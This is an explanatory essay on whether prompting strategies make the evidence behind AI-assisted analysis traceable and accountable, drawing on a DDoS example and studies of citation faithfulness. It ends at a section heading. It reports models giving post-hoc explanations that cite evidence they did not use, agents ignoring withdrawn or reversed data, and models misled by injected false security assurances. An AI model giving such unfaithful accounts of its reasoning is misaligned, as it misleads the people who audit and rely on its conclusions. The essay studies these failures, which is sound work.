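# Whether prompting makes the evidence behind AI-assisted analysis traceable and accountable

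## Answers, explanations and evidence in AI-assisted analysis

In AI-assisted analysis, a person gives material to a large language model and uses the output to reach a conclusion. A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what follows the text it has received. The material may be a contract, medical notes or a log of computer activity. The conclusion may be minor, such as that a clause allows early termination, or serious, such as that network traffic is an attack and should be blocked. The model often returns an explanation with the conclusion, and the explanation often cites evidence such as a page, a quoted sentence or a figure from a table.

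Those pointers matter to anyone who must rely on the conclusion or defend it later. The person who writes the instructions can ask for them in several ways. Whether a given way of asking makes the evidence easier to follow and answer for is a separate question from whether it makes the answers right more often.

### What the model receives and returns

In many tasks the input consists of documents. The user may paste them in, or a search system may find passages that match the question and add them to the input before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, also describes systems in which the model answers first and a search then looks for sources that match the answer. These sources cannot have contributed to the answer, however closely they match it.

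In other tasks the input is a row of data with named fields, which analysts call features. The invented record below summarises ten seconds of traffic to one company's server.

| Feature | Value in the record | Usual range on this server |
|---|---|---|
| Packets per second | 8,400 | 50 to 900 |
| Distinct source addresses | 2,300 | 10 to 150 |
| Mean packet size (bytes) | 62 | 60 to 500 |

The model must classify the record as normal traffic or as a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a server until it can no longer serve its real users. *Strengthening Human-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Integrity in LLMs via a Structured Prompt Framework* (Zhou, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of models' answers on this kind of task with the quality of the evidence in their explanations.

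The output can contain an answer ("attack"), an explanation a few sentences long, and evidence citations. An evidence citation is a pointer to a particular source, passage, quotation or data value. "The packet rate is 8,400 per second" contains a citation because it points to a specific data value, while "The traffic looks abnormal" is an explanation without one. Citations also vary in precision. Schreieder and colleagues list whole documents, paragraphs, sentences and single table cells among the things that systems cite, and finding the evidence takes a reader much more work when the citation points to a sixty-page report than when it points to a cell.

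### Prompting strategies

A prompt is the input that guides a model's output. It can include an instruction, the material for analysis, worked examples and a description of the format wanted. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) describes these components and catalogues 58 text-based techniques. A prompting strategy is a deliberate way of wording or structuring instructions. Five strategies recur in the debate about evidence, and the table gives an invented wording of each for the traffic record.

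| Strategy | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Answer only | "Classify this record as attack or normal. Reply with one word." |
| Chain-of-thought | "Work through the record step by step, then classify it." |
| Few-shot examples | Three earlier records, each with its correct label and a short explanation, followed by the new record |
| Fixed output layout | "Reply under three headings: observation, evidence, conclusion." |
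| Evidence requirement | "For each statement, name the feature and copy the value that supports it. Leave out any statement that no value supports." |

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Schulhoff and colleagues trace it to prompts that included a worked example, and describe a simpler version that only adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step." It became popular because it improved answers in mathematics and reasoning. The steps also look like an explanation, but that was not the original reason for asking for them.

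Newer models complicate this strategy. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, they generate internal reasoning before they respond, so the prompt no longer has to request it. The explanation a user reads may then be separate text from that reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* accordingly advises developers to drop detailed step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. It still tells them to include citation rules in the prompt that specify which claims need support, how much evidence is enough, and what the model should do when evidence is missing.

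A few-shot prompt includes solved examples, unlike a zero-shot prompt. If the explanations in those examples quote feature values, they can encourage the model to do the same without an explicit rule.

A developer can fix the layout of a response without relying on the wording of the prompt. With OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the developer supplies a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields that a response must contain, and the output conforms to it. For the traffic record, a schema could require an "evidence" field and restrict it to the names of real features. This would rule out invented features, but it would not ensure that the chosen feature was a good reason for the answer. A layout also does not produce citations by itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in its documentation that a model asked for a structured response is unlikely to cite unless the prompt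 demands citations inside that structure. The layout and the evidence requirement are therefore separate instructions, even though many prompts contain both.

An evidence requirement instructs the model to point to the evidence for its answer. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide to limiting false or unsupported output, gives two versions for documents. In one, the model first extracts word-for-word quotations and then bases its analysis only on them. In the other, the model writes a draft, searches for a quotation to support each claim, and deletes any claim for which it finds none. Both may give the reader claims with quotations attached. But in the second version, the model wrote each claim before finding the quotation, so the quotation can serve as a check on the claim but cannot be where the claim came from.

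The closest equivalent for rows of data is feature anchoring, which ties each step of an explanation to a named, measurable input field, such as packet rate.

### Traceability and accountability

Traceability is a reader's ability to follow a conclusion back to the evidence offered for it. If the output is "attack, because the packet rate is 8,400 per second", a reader can check that rate in the record, whereas "attack" alone gives the reader no evidence to check. This definition covers the evidence presented in the output, not what happened inside the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to mean the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time.

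A conclusion is accountable when others can ask an identifiable person or body to justify it and can use the record to test the justification. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) adopts a widely used framework by the scholar Mark Bovens, which has five elements: an actor, a forum, a relationship between them, an account that the actor gives, and consequences. The forum might be a court, a supervisor or an auditor. In this framework the actor is a person, group or organisation, such as the developer or user of the system, so the language model cannot be the actor.

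An analysis can easily be traceable without anyone being accountable for it. Suppose that the answer "attack" triggers an automatic block on all 2,300 source addresses, and that some belong to customers, who complain. The trace leads back to a number in a row of data, but not to the person who decided that a model's answer was sufficient grounds for a block, or to the engineer who changed the prompt the week before. Ojewale and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which model version was running, which prompt templates were active and who approved the deployment, and even a perfect quotation from the bank's lending policy would not provide that information. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) lists traceability, a matter of documentation,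 separately from answerability, which requires a human chain of responsibility.

Having a record of a decision is also different from having a good reason for it. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, distinguishes the question of how things relate to one another from the question of whether the evidence available at the time justified the decision, and argues that only the second can be answered "no". Azarang writes about the release of AI software, but the distinction also applies here. If the packet rate had been 950 against a usual maximum of 900, an explanation citing it would be fully traceable, but the rate would still be a poor reason for cutting off 2,300 addresses.

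Accountability depends on traceability, because without a record of the evidence, the forum has nothing to test the account against.

### Four questions about one answer

Suppose the traffic in the invented record really was an attack, and the model answers, "Attack. The packet rate is 8,400 packets per second, far above the usual maximum of 900."

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the answer matches the known label. The evaluator doesn't consider the explanation when checking for a match, so a lucky guess also counts as correct.

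To check the citation, the reader looks up the value in the record and finds 8,400. If the output had contained 84,000, the answer would still be right but the citation would be false. For documents, the corresponding procedure is a verbatim check, an automatic test of whether a quotation appears word for word in its source. It takes little effort and almost no judgement, so it can't detect when a genuine quotation is irrelevant.

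Citation support means that the cited material, read on its own, backs the statement to which the model has attached it. A rate more than nine times the usual maximum is good evidence of a flood, but not proof, because a sudden burst of public interest can also increase traffic. If the explanation had cited the mean packet size of 62 bytes, the value would have been real but would not have supported the conclusion, since 62 is within the usual range. Checking whether a value supports the conclusion requires some knowledge of networks but no access to the model.

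Reading alone cannot show whether the answer would have changed had the value been normal. Finding out requires an intervention test, in which someone runs the model again on an altered record. The three runs might come out as follows.

| Run | Packets per second | Distinct source addresses | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 8,400 | 2,300 | Attack |
| Packet rate made normal | 400 | 2,300 | Attack |
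| Source count made normal | 8,400 | 40 | Normal |

Lowering the packet rate doesn't change the answer. That result alone wouldn't show that the packet rate was irrelevant, because the model might have had two reasons, each sufficient for the answer. The last run rules this out for these values, since the answer is "normal" when the packet rate is very high and there are few sources. The answer depended on the number of source addresses, which is missing from the explanation. The output therefore passes the first three questions and fails the fourth. A reader couldn't detect this failure from the wording, because another model whose answer did depend on the packet rate could have returned the same two sentences.

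The missing property is citation faithfulness, which means that the model relied on the cited material to produce the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define a citation to a document as faithful if the document was retrieved for the model, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the model did not use the document to produce the answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

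The terminology is unsettled. Wallat and colleagues call citation support "citation correctness" and note that earlier authors had called it "faithfulness". A related term, explanation faithfulness, means that the explanation as a whole names the factors that actually produced the answer.

Information can also influence what an AI system does without supporting it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of record-keeping for AI systems that act over many steps, points out that a false item in a system's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. The survey classes a citation that the system generates as a self-report, the weakest kind of record in its scheme.

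How much the fourth question matters depends on what the analyst wants from the explanation. The packet rate is a sound reason to block this particular traffic, whether or not the model used it. But the explanation is misleading if the analyst wants to predict how the model will behave. An analyst who believed it would expect the model to catch a flood from forty very fast machines, but the model let one through in the last run in the table.

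Disagreements about evidence in AI-assisted analysis tend to be about which checks an output must pass. One view is that a model with a well-measured record of right answers can be relied on, whatever its explanations contain. Another is that structured prompts, which require set steps, named features and fixed layouts, give analysts the traceability they need. A stricter view requires citations that a reader or a program can check against the source, since a well-organised explanation can still cite a value that is missing from the source or does not support the claim. The strictest view is that a citation must show what the model actually used, which takes evidence about the model's behaviour as well as its text.

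## The case for judging by accuracy, and what accuracy misses

The fullest arguments for relying on accuracy alone come from medicine, where people have long used treatments that work without knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still can't say for certain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

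Defenders of the accuracy-first view apply the same standard to AI. If an opaque model finds more tumours than a transparent one, choosing the transparent one means missing tumours. A doctor's own judgement is often just as hard to inspect, whereas anyone can run a model on thousands of known cases and count the errors. Defenders would use a model only for tasks on which tests have established its accuracy, much as a drug is licensed only for certain conditions. They also call for trials against current practice and repeated checks once the model is in use. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) likewise bases trust on validation studies and on studies of how a model affects decisions.

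Explanations may also make errors harder to catch. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes an experiment that the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi presented in a 2020 talk. People were less likely to notice a model's obvious mistakes when they could see its formula than when they saw no reasoning. Ghassemi and colleagues later argued that explanations can help people study a model as a whole but not decide about one patient. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), their argument is that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the individual case, so they fall back on intuition.

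Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine can have both thorough testing and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice, so an explanation that exposes an implausible model beforehand can prevent a wasted trial. They add that the usefulness of an explanation depends on the kind of input. When a method highlights part of a scan, the doctor doesn't know what the model recognised there, but when it singles out a patient's glucose level, the doctor can judge whether that is a sensible reason. An evidence citation from a language model is more like the glucose level, because a reader can look it up. The medical case against explanations is therefore weaker when applied to citations. But the case for accuracy depends on what a good accuracy score establishes, not on that argument.

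### Equal accuracy from different evidence

Suppose two systems classify records of traffic to a company's server, and the company tests them on 100 attacks and 100 normal records. System A uses the number of distinct source addresses. System B uses only the time of day, and labels anything between midnight and 6 a.m. an attack. In the test set, 90 of the attacks and 10 of the normal records happen to fall within those hours, so System B classifies 90 attacks and 90 normal records correctly, or 180 of the 200. System A also gets 90 of each kind right.

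| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Input it relies on | Number of source addresses | Time of day |
| Accuracy on the test set | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Correct answers that reverse when the source count does | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Accuracy once attacks spread evenly over the day | 180 of 200 (90%) | 115 of 200 (57.5%) |

The third row reports an intervention test in which the tester takes each record that a system classified correctly, replaces its source count with one typical of the other class, and leaves the time unchanged. System A changes its answer every time, and System B never does. The last row shows the practical consequence when attackers stop preferring the night. Only a quarter of their attacks then fall within the six hours, and System B classifies 25 + 90 = 115 records correctly.

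A defender of accuracy would say that the company should have tested on records from more months and more servers. That is a good answer, and the medical version of the view requires such testing. But it would reveal System B's reliance on the time of day only if some of the extra records contained daytime attacks. A tester who didn't suspect this reliance would collect such records only by luck, whereas an intervention test creates the missing cases on purpose.

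### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran such a test on AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps. The agents answered 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, Zhang and Li prepared one version of the data with the evidence intact, one with it removed and one with it reversed. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had the intended effect.

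One benchmark question is which of four genes marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The benchmark's answer is PECAM1. Sixteen runs by six agents produced these results.

| Version of the data | What the data support | Runs that responded accordingly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | PECAM1 | 16 of 16 |
| Cells and genes reordered, identifiers renamed | PECAM1 | 16 of 16 |
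| PECAM1 deleted | No answer | 3 of 16 |
| Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 exchanged | PAX7 | 5 of 16 |

One agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". Accuracy on this question is 100%, but only three runs responded to both the deletion and the exchange.

Zhang and Li turn this into a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), the share of runs that satisfy three conditions together:

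EGA = Pr[ a(E) = c, and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent flags W), and a(F) = c′ ]

Here a(·) is the agent's answer on a version of the data, E is the original version, W is the version with the evidence withdrawn, and F is the version with the evidence reversed. The benchmark's answer is c, and c′ is the answer that the reversed data support. An agent flags W by stating explicitly that the data do not support an answer. An agent that does this can keep its answer after the evidence is withdrawn and still meet the condition.

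Agents built on three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy but only 41% EGA. They also answered 83% of the questions correctly with no data. When the evidence supported a different option, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The agents also ranked differently on the two measures. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol answered every question correctly and had the lowest EGA, at 31% and 33%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy (87%) and the highest EGA (56%). With only six agents, this reversal isn't statistically significant, and part of Haiku's lead comes from changing its answer after a withdrawal without saying that evidence was missing.

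The 41% probably understates how much the agents used the data. An agent can check the other three genes, rule them out, and infer that the fourth is right. That is a legitimate use of evidence, but it earns no credit if the agent keeps its answer after the withdrawal without flagging the gap. About one in five correct runs fitted this pattern. Counting them all would raise the figure to roughly 60%, still far below 95%.

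A scientist might also have good reason to distrust data that contradict textbook biology, but most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. The Claude agents now followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Evidently, the agents could analyse the data, but what they already knew about the genes had been competing with it.

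Reading an agent's steps doesn't solve the problem, just as reading the explanation of the traffic record couldn't show which value the answer depended on. Language models that judged runs using the benchmark's answer and the agent's steps tended to favour runs that ignored the data. A run that followed the reversed data outscored one that ignored it only about 12% of the time. Telling the judges to grade whether the data supported the answer, and not just whether the answer agreed with the benchmark, raised that figure to 73% for one judge and 83% for another.

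Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. On a synthetic genetics problem, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 between two groups, and −1.87 after Zhang and Li swapped them. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40. The estimate followed the change in the evidence exactly, but it scored zero both times because it was too far from the true value to pass.

### When models follow the text

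In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch (2026) found that models able to answer questions about published cancer trials without the evidence did not tend to ignore it, contrary to what the gene questions might suggest. Three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5) had to answer in one word whether each of 250 trials had met its main goal, under five conditions. One condition supplied only the trial's digital object identifier (DOI), the code that identifies a publication.

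| What the model received | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96–97% |
| Title only | 79–88% |
| DOI only | 63–67% |
| Title and abstract with the main result reversed | 96–99% |
| The reversed text and the original DOI | 95–99% |

In the last two rows, the correct answer is the one in the altered text. Always answering "positive" would give 58.4%.

The title-only scores don't reflect recall alone, since some titles include the result. A DOI doesn't include the result, but it can reveal the journal and year, which could help a model guess because journals differ in how often they publish successful trials. The evidence for recall from the DOI is also weak. Only GPT-5.2 clearly exceeded the 58.4% baseline, which falls within the 95% confidence interval for Gemini and Claude (57% to 69%).

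The models nearly always followed the text of the reversed abstracts, whatever they had retained from training about these trials. This counts in their favour, because someone extracting results from papers wants answers based on the text. However, a model that does this would also repeat a fabricated result. Windisch reversed explicit statements of the outcome, so the experiment doesn't cover evidence that is incomplete or only subtly contradictory.

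The two studies together resemble the invented example of the two traffic systems. The Claude agents were 95% accurate on the gene questions and the three trial classifiers were 96–97% accurate, but when the evidence was reversed, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and the classifiers in 96–99%. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. A likely reason for the gap is that an abstract states its result in a sentence, whereas the agents had to calculate theirs and already knew what the textbooks say. A user could not have seen this difference from the accuracy scores.

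### Whether wrong answers come with wrong evidence

Accuracy would be a better guide to the quality of evidence if wrong answers and poor evidence mostly occurred together. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) examined this with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. The study used 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify the correct answer. The models quoted their evidence before answering. The figures below are for GPT-4, and the evidence score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of marked passages that the model found with the share of its quotations that matched them.

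| Dataset and task | Evidence score, right answers | Evidence score, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact: does an abstract support a claim? | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| WikiAttack: is a comment a personal attack? | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Evidence Inference: which treatment did better? | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| MultiRC: reading comprehension | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HealthFC: is a health claim true? | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The link is very strong in SciFact and WikiAttack and much weaker in the other three datasets. In HealthFC, the difference isn't statistically significant. Gemini showed the same large gaps in the first two datasets and almost none in the others.

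Scoring probably explains part of the strong link between accuracy and evidence scores. In WikiAttack, people marked passages only in comments they considered attacks. If a model calls a harmless comment an attack and quotes a phrase from it, the phrase has no marked passage to match, so the wrong answer automatically gets a low evidence score. SciFact has a similar category for abstracts that contain no relevant information.

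HealthFC raises a different difficulty, because GPT-4's evidence matched the marked passages poorly even when its answers were right. In 65% of the cases where it had missed much of the marked evidence, GPT-4 answered correctly both with those passages supplied and with them removed. Elbakian and Carton take this to mean that the documents contained other usable evidence. But GPT-4 may simply have known the answers to some health questions already, as the Claude agents knew their genes, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the quotations beside it are the right ones, and on some tasks a wrong answer says little about them either. (Whether asking for quotations changes accuracy is a separate matter.)

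### Evidence that matters without raising the score

A team might also judge evidence by its effect on accuracy and drop evidence that doesn't change the score. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study of software security, shows why this is risky. Liu and Gao asked language models to decide whether C or C++ functions contained a vulnerability. Some prompts included notes from static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it. The notes listed risky operations and the safety checks that protected them.

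Adding all the true notes raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points in each of two DeepSeek configurations, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Liu and Gao then inserted false assurances that a missing safety check was present. Compared with true notes about the same operations, these assurances cut the share of vulnerable functions that one DeepSeek model detected from 75% to 64%. The share fell by 13 to 19 points in four of seven other models. These drops show that the models had been relying on the notes, which their accuracy with true notes did not reveal.

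False alarms, notes wrongly claiming that a repaired function lacked a check, didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and the first DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 67% to 79%. The models' answers suggest that an alarm led them to examine the code, where they found the check, while an assurance gave them a reason to stop looking. The size of the effect of false assurances varies between samples. On a fresh set of functions, they lowered the same DeepSeek model's accuracy by 6 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

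Rewording the prompt didn't reliably improve accuracy. Presenting each assurance as a claim to verify raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points in the first sample, but on new functions the gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Using a separate model call to check every note against the code before the audit worked better. In a test planned in advance, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, gained half as much, which wasn't statistically significant.

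### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy alone is a reasonable basis for reliance when new inputs resemble the test cases and errors come to light quickly. Suppose a model sorts invoices by department. A department that receives the wrong invoice returns it the same day, so the number of returns tracks the model's accuracy, and nobody needs to know which words the model relied on. Cinà and colleagues similarly accept accuracy alone for software that speeds up the reconstruction of medical images, but not for a tool that predicts complications if doctors are meant to weigh its reasons. Even System B, which relies on the time of day, would do limited harm if analysts labelled the traffic every day, because they would see accuracy collapse soon after the attackers changed their hours. If labels took three months to arrive, System B would keep missing most attacks until then.

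Accuracy is harder to judge under new conditions, and sometimes using the model creates those conditions. One model for predicting death from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as low-risk. That was correct in the hospital records, because doctors sent those patients to intensive care and the extra treatment saved lives. If a hospital used the score to decide who needed intensive care, it would withhold the treatment that had made the prediction true. Judging by accuracy would rightly require testing the model on that decision before using it, but past records can't supply that test because they reflect the extra care that patients with asthma received. An explanation that listed asthma as a reason for low risk would alert a doctor to the problem before any patient was harmed.

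Accuracy is least useful when someone contests a single decision. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review of the arguments about decision-support systems, reports the view that the need for explanation grows with the consequences of the decision. Suppose System A examines 10,000 records, of which 100 are attacks, and is right about 90% of each kind. It flags 90 attacks and 990 normal records, so only about one flagged record in twelve is an attack. A customer whose address the company has blocked can learn more from that figure than from "90% accurate", but the figure is the same for every blocked customer. Someone has to examine the evidence in this customer's own record to find out whether it is one of the 90 attacks or the 990 normal records.

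## The case that structured prompts make evidence traceable

Supporters of structured prompts argue that a developer can use the right prompt to get explanations that include evidence from the individual record, such as "2,300 source addresses, against a usual maximum of 150".

Zhou and colleagues, at the University of Turku in Finland, give the most detailed argument that structured prompts make evidence traceable. They argue that security teams need a clear chain of evidence and clearly assigned responsibility, and that vague reasoning adds false alarms and makes audits harder. Writing prompts is cheaper than retraining a model, and prompts are easier to audit because anyone can read them. In their view, prompts matter most for models that an organisation runs on its own computers to keep its traffic data private. These models tend to be small and lack the background instructions that commercial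 services add.

### Sixteen instructions

Zhou and colleagues describe three types of chain-of-thought prompt. A free prompt is an instruction to reason step by step, with few other limits. An evidence-locked prompt adds the rule that conclusions must rest on the information supplied. A structured prompt requires the model to follow a security analyst's routine, from detecting a threat to assessing the risk and recommending an action.

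Their experiment focuses on structured prompting. They assemble sixteen instructions in four categories: context and scope, evidence and traceability, the structure of the reasoning, and rules specific to security. Ten instructions go into the system prompt, which sets standing rules for the model, and six go into the user prompt, which sets the task. *Systematic Prompt Framework for Qualitative Data Analysis* (Adeseye, Isoaho and Tahir, 2025), which two members of the group co-wrote, had already proposed a framework of system and user prompts.

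| Prompt | Instructions |
|---|---|
| System | Act as a cybersecurity analyst; stay within the task; use only this dataset; avoid unstated assumptions; infer nothing beyond the data; follow the order observation, evidence, conclusion; acknowledge uncertainty; limit the depth of the reasoning; reason step by step; verify the final answer |
| User | Cite evidence for each inference; anchor the reasoning in measurable features; justify each anomaly; match the attack to a known type; concentrate on the relevant features; look for anomalies in trends over time |

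The evidence-citation instruction requires the model to connect each inference to a feature of the data, and feature anchoring rules out vague features such as "suspicious sources". The instruction to justify anomalies requires the model to explain why the cited value is abnormal. For the invented traffic record, the result might be: "Observation: 2,300 distinct source addresses in ten seconds. Evidence: the usual range is 10 to 150. Conclusion: attack, probably a flood from many machines." A reader can check the observation and the evidence against the record in a few seconds.

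Putting observations first and the conclusion last also avoids asking the model to defend an answer it has just written. *Integrating Large Language Models with Internet of Things Applications* (2024), an earlier study of DDoS detection, found that the model tended to invent reasoning after the fact when the prompt supplied the label. However, newer models may settle on an answer in their internal reasoning before they write anything.

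### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues took 400 records from a public dataset of network traffic. Each record has 23 columns, and a label marks it as normal traffic or an attack. They report results for eleven models, ranging from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to ChatGPT-5.1. They gave each model four prompts. They wrote one unstructured and one structured prompt themselves, and had ChatGPT write another of each.

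Besides measuring accuracy, the study had two researchers score the explanations by hand on four qualities, and it averages their scores.

| Score | What the raters looked for | Matching instruction in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reasoning tied to observable features, such as traffic rates | Cite evidence; anchor reasoning in measurable features |
| Faithfulness | No unsupported assumptions or invented claims | Use only this dataset; infer nothing beyond it |
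| Structure | The order observation, evidence, conclusion | Follow that order |
| Taxonomy | A recognised type of attack that the features support | Match the attack to a known type |

In tests of four of the larger models with the researchers' own prompts, accuracy and explanation scores were both higher with the framework than without it.

| Model | Accuracy | Evidence | Faithfulness | Structure | Taxonomy |
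|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 86.2 → 87.6% | 1.32 → 1.48 | 1.30 → 1.46 | 1.38 → 1.54 | 1.28 → 1.44 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.9 → 90.1% | 1.44 → 1.58 | 1.42 → 1.56 | 1.48 → 1.62 | 1.38 → 1.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.5 → 90.9% | 1.50 → 1.64 | 1.48 → 1.62 | 1.54 → 1.68 | 1.44 → 1.58 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 91.0 → 92.0% | 1.55 → 1.66 | 1.52 → 1.64 | 1.58 → 1.70 | 1.48 → 1.60 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that structured prompting mainly improves explanations, and that small models benefit most. They report that for models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, explanations improved by more than 35–40% and accuracy by less than 5%.

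The write-up makes these results hard to check. The text lists Gemma models with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the results are for models with 2, 12 and 27 billion, and they include a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that the text doesn't list. Some accuracies, such as 84.6%, can't come from a single pass over 400 records, because each record changes accuracy by 0.25 percentage points. They may be averages of repeated runs, which the paper doesn't mention. With eleven models and four prompts, each rater would have had 17,600 explanations to score, and the paper doesn't report whether the raters scored all of them or only a sample.

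There are no significance tests for the gains either. ChatGPT-5.1's gain of one percentage point is four records out of 400. One model could gain that much by chance, though chance is less likely to explain a rise in every model.

### How large the gains are

A percentage gain depends on the starting point, and the small models started low. Gemma-2B's faithfulness score rose from 0.70 to 1.02 with the researchers' prompts, a gain of 0.32 points, or 45.7%. ChatGPT-5.1's evidence score rose from 1.72 to 1.82 with the prompts that ChatGPT wrote, a gain of 0.10 points, or 5.8%. Gemma-2B gained about eight times as much in percentage terms but only about three times as much in points.

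Zhou and colleagues describe the scores as ordinal, meaning that the levels are ranked, but don't give the lowest and highest levels. The averages run from about 0.7 to 1.86, which would fit levels of 0, 1 and 2. If 2 is the maximum, each of the framework's gains can also be expressed as a share of the gap to a perfect score. The table does this for faithfulness with the researchers' prompts.

| Model | Faithfulness | Gain in points | Percentage gain | Share of the gap to 2 closed |
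|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.70 → 1.02 | 0.32 | 45.7% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.04 → 1.30 | 0.26 | 25.0% | 27% |
| Gemma-27B | 1.24 → 1.40 | 0.16 | 12.9% | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.48 → 1.62 | 0.14 | 9.5% | 27% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 1.52 → 1.64 | 0.12 | 7.9% | 25% |

By this measure, the models benefit about equally and the special advantage for small ones disappears.

The equivalent measure for accuracy is the share of wrong answers that the framework removed, which was 11% for Qwen3-8B, 8% for Gemma-27B, 13% for Llama-3.3-70B and 11% for ChatGPT-5.1. By this measure, structure would still help explanations more than answers, but by a factor of two or three, a much smaller gap than 45.7% against less than 5%.

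Both conclusions depend on the assumed maximum. If it were 3, Gemma-2B would have closed 14% of its gap, compared with 8% for ChatGPT-5.1, so the small model would have gained more. ChatGPT-5.1's explanations would also have improved slightly less than its answers. A maximum of 2 seems more likely given the range of the averages, but confirming this would require the missing scoring criteria.

### What the raters scored

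Two people can read the same explanation differently, so Zhou and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of explanations that both raters scored the same, and Pₑ is the share they would score the same by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. If they match on 90 of 100 explanations and chance would produce 50 matches, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. The study's kappa values are 0.87 for evidence, 0.84 for faithfulness, 0.89 for structure and 0.82 for taxonomy. These are high, and Zhou and colleagues take them to confirm that the improvements don't depend on subjective interpretation.

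But raters can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose two raters score 50 structured and 50 unstructured explanations. Both give a 2 to every explanation with the three headings and a 1 to the rest, without checking any numbers against the record. They agree on all 100 explanations, while chance would produce 50 agreements, so kappa is 1.

The raters in Turku could have done something like this unintentionally. They had also produced the prompts, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which prompt was behind each explanation. Hiding it would have been difficult anyway, because the structured prompt results in a recognisable layout. Knowing where a text comes from can affect how people judge its reasoning. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared judgements of fallacies in comments with and without a label stating whether a human or an AI had written them, and found that the labels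 biased people more than they biased language models.

There is some reason to suspect that the scores reflect a general impression. With the researchers' prompts, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B both gained exactly 0.14 points on each of the four scores (evidence, faithfulness, structure and taxonomy), and Qwen3-32B gained 0.16 on each. It would be odd for four separate qualities to improve by identical amounts. The pattern could come from what psychologists call the halo effect, in which an overall impression spreads into scores that are meant to be separate, though that isn't the only possible cause.

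Even careful, unbiased raters would largely have been scoring whether the model followed instructions, because the framework has an instruction for each of the four qualities. A model will produce three headings more often when asked for them. Compliance is still useful to measure, because small models often fail to follow instructions. An analyst who wants named features is better off when the model supplies them, but their presence doesn't show that the model named the right ones.

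"Faithfulness" also has a narrow meaning here, that the explanation adds nothing unsupported. The explanation in the earlier invented example cited the packet rate when the answer depended on the number of source addresses. It would still score well, because the rate is real and abnormal. Zhou and colleagues ran no intervention test that could have exposed such a mismatch.

They also state that the models' reasoning surpasses the approach of security analysts. The study has no explanations by analysts to compare it with.

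### Which instructions produce the gains

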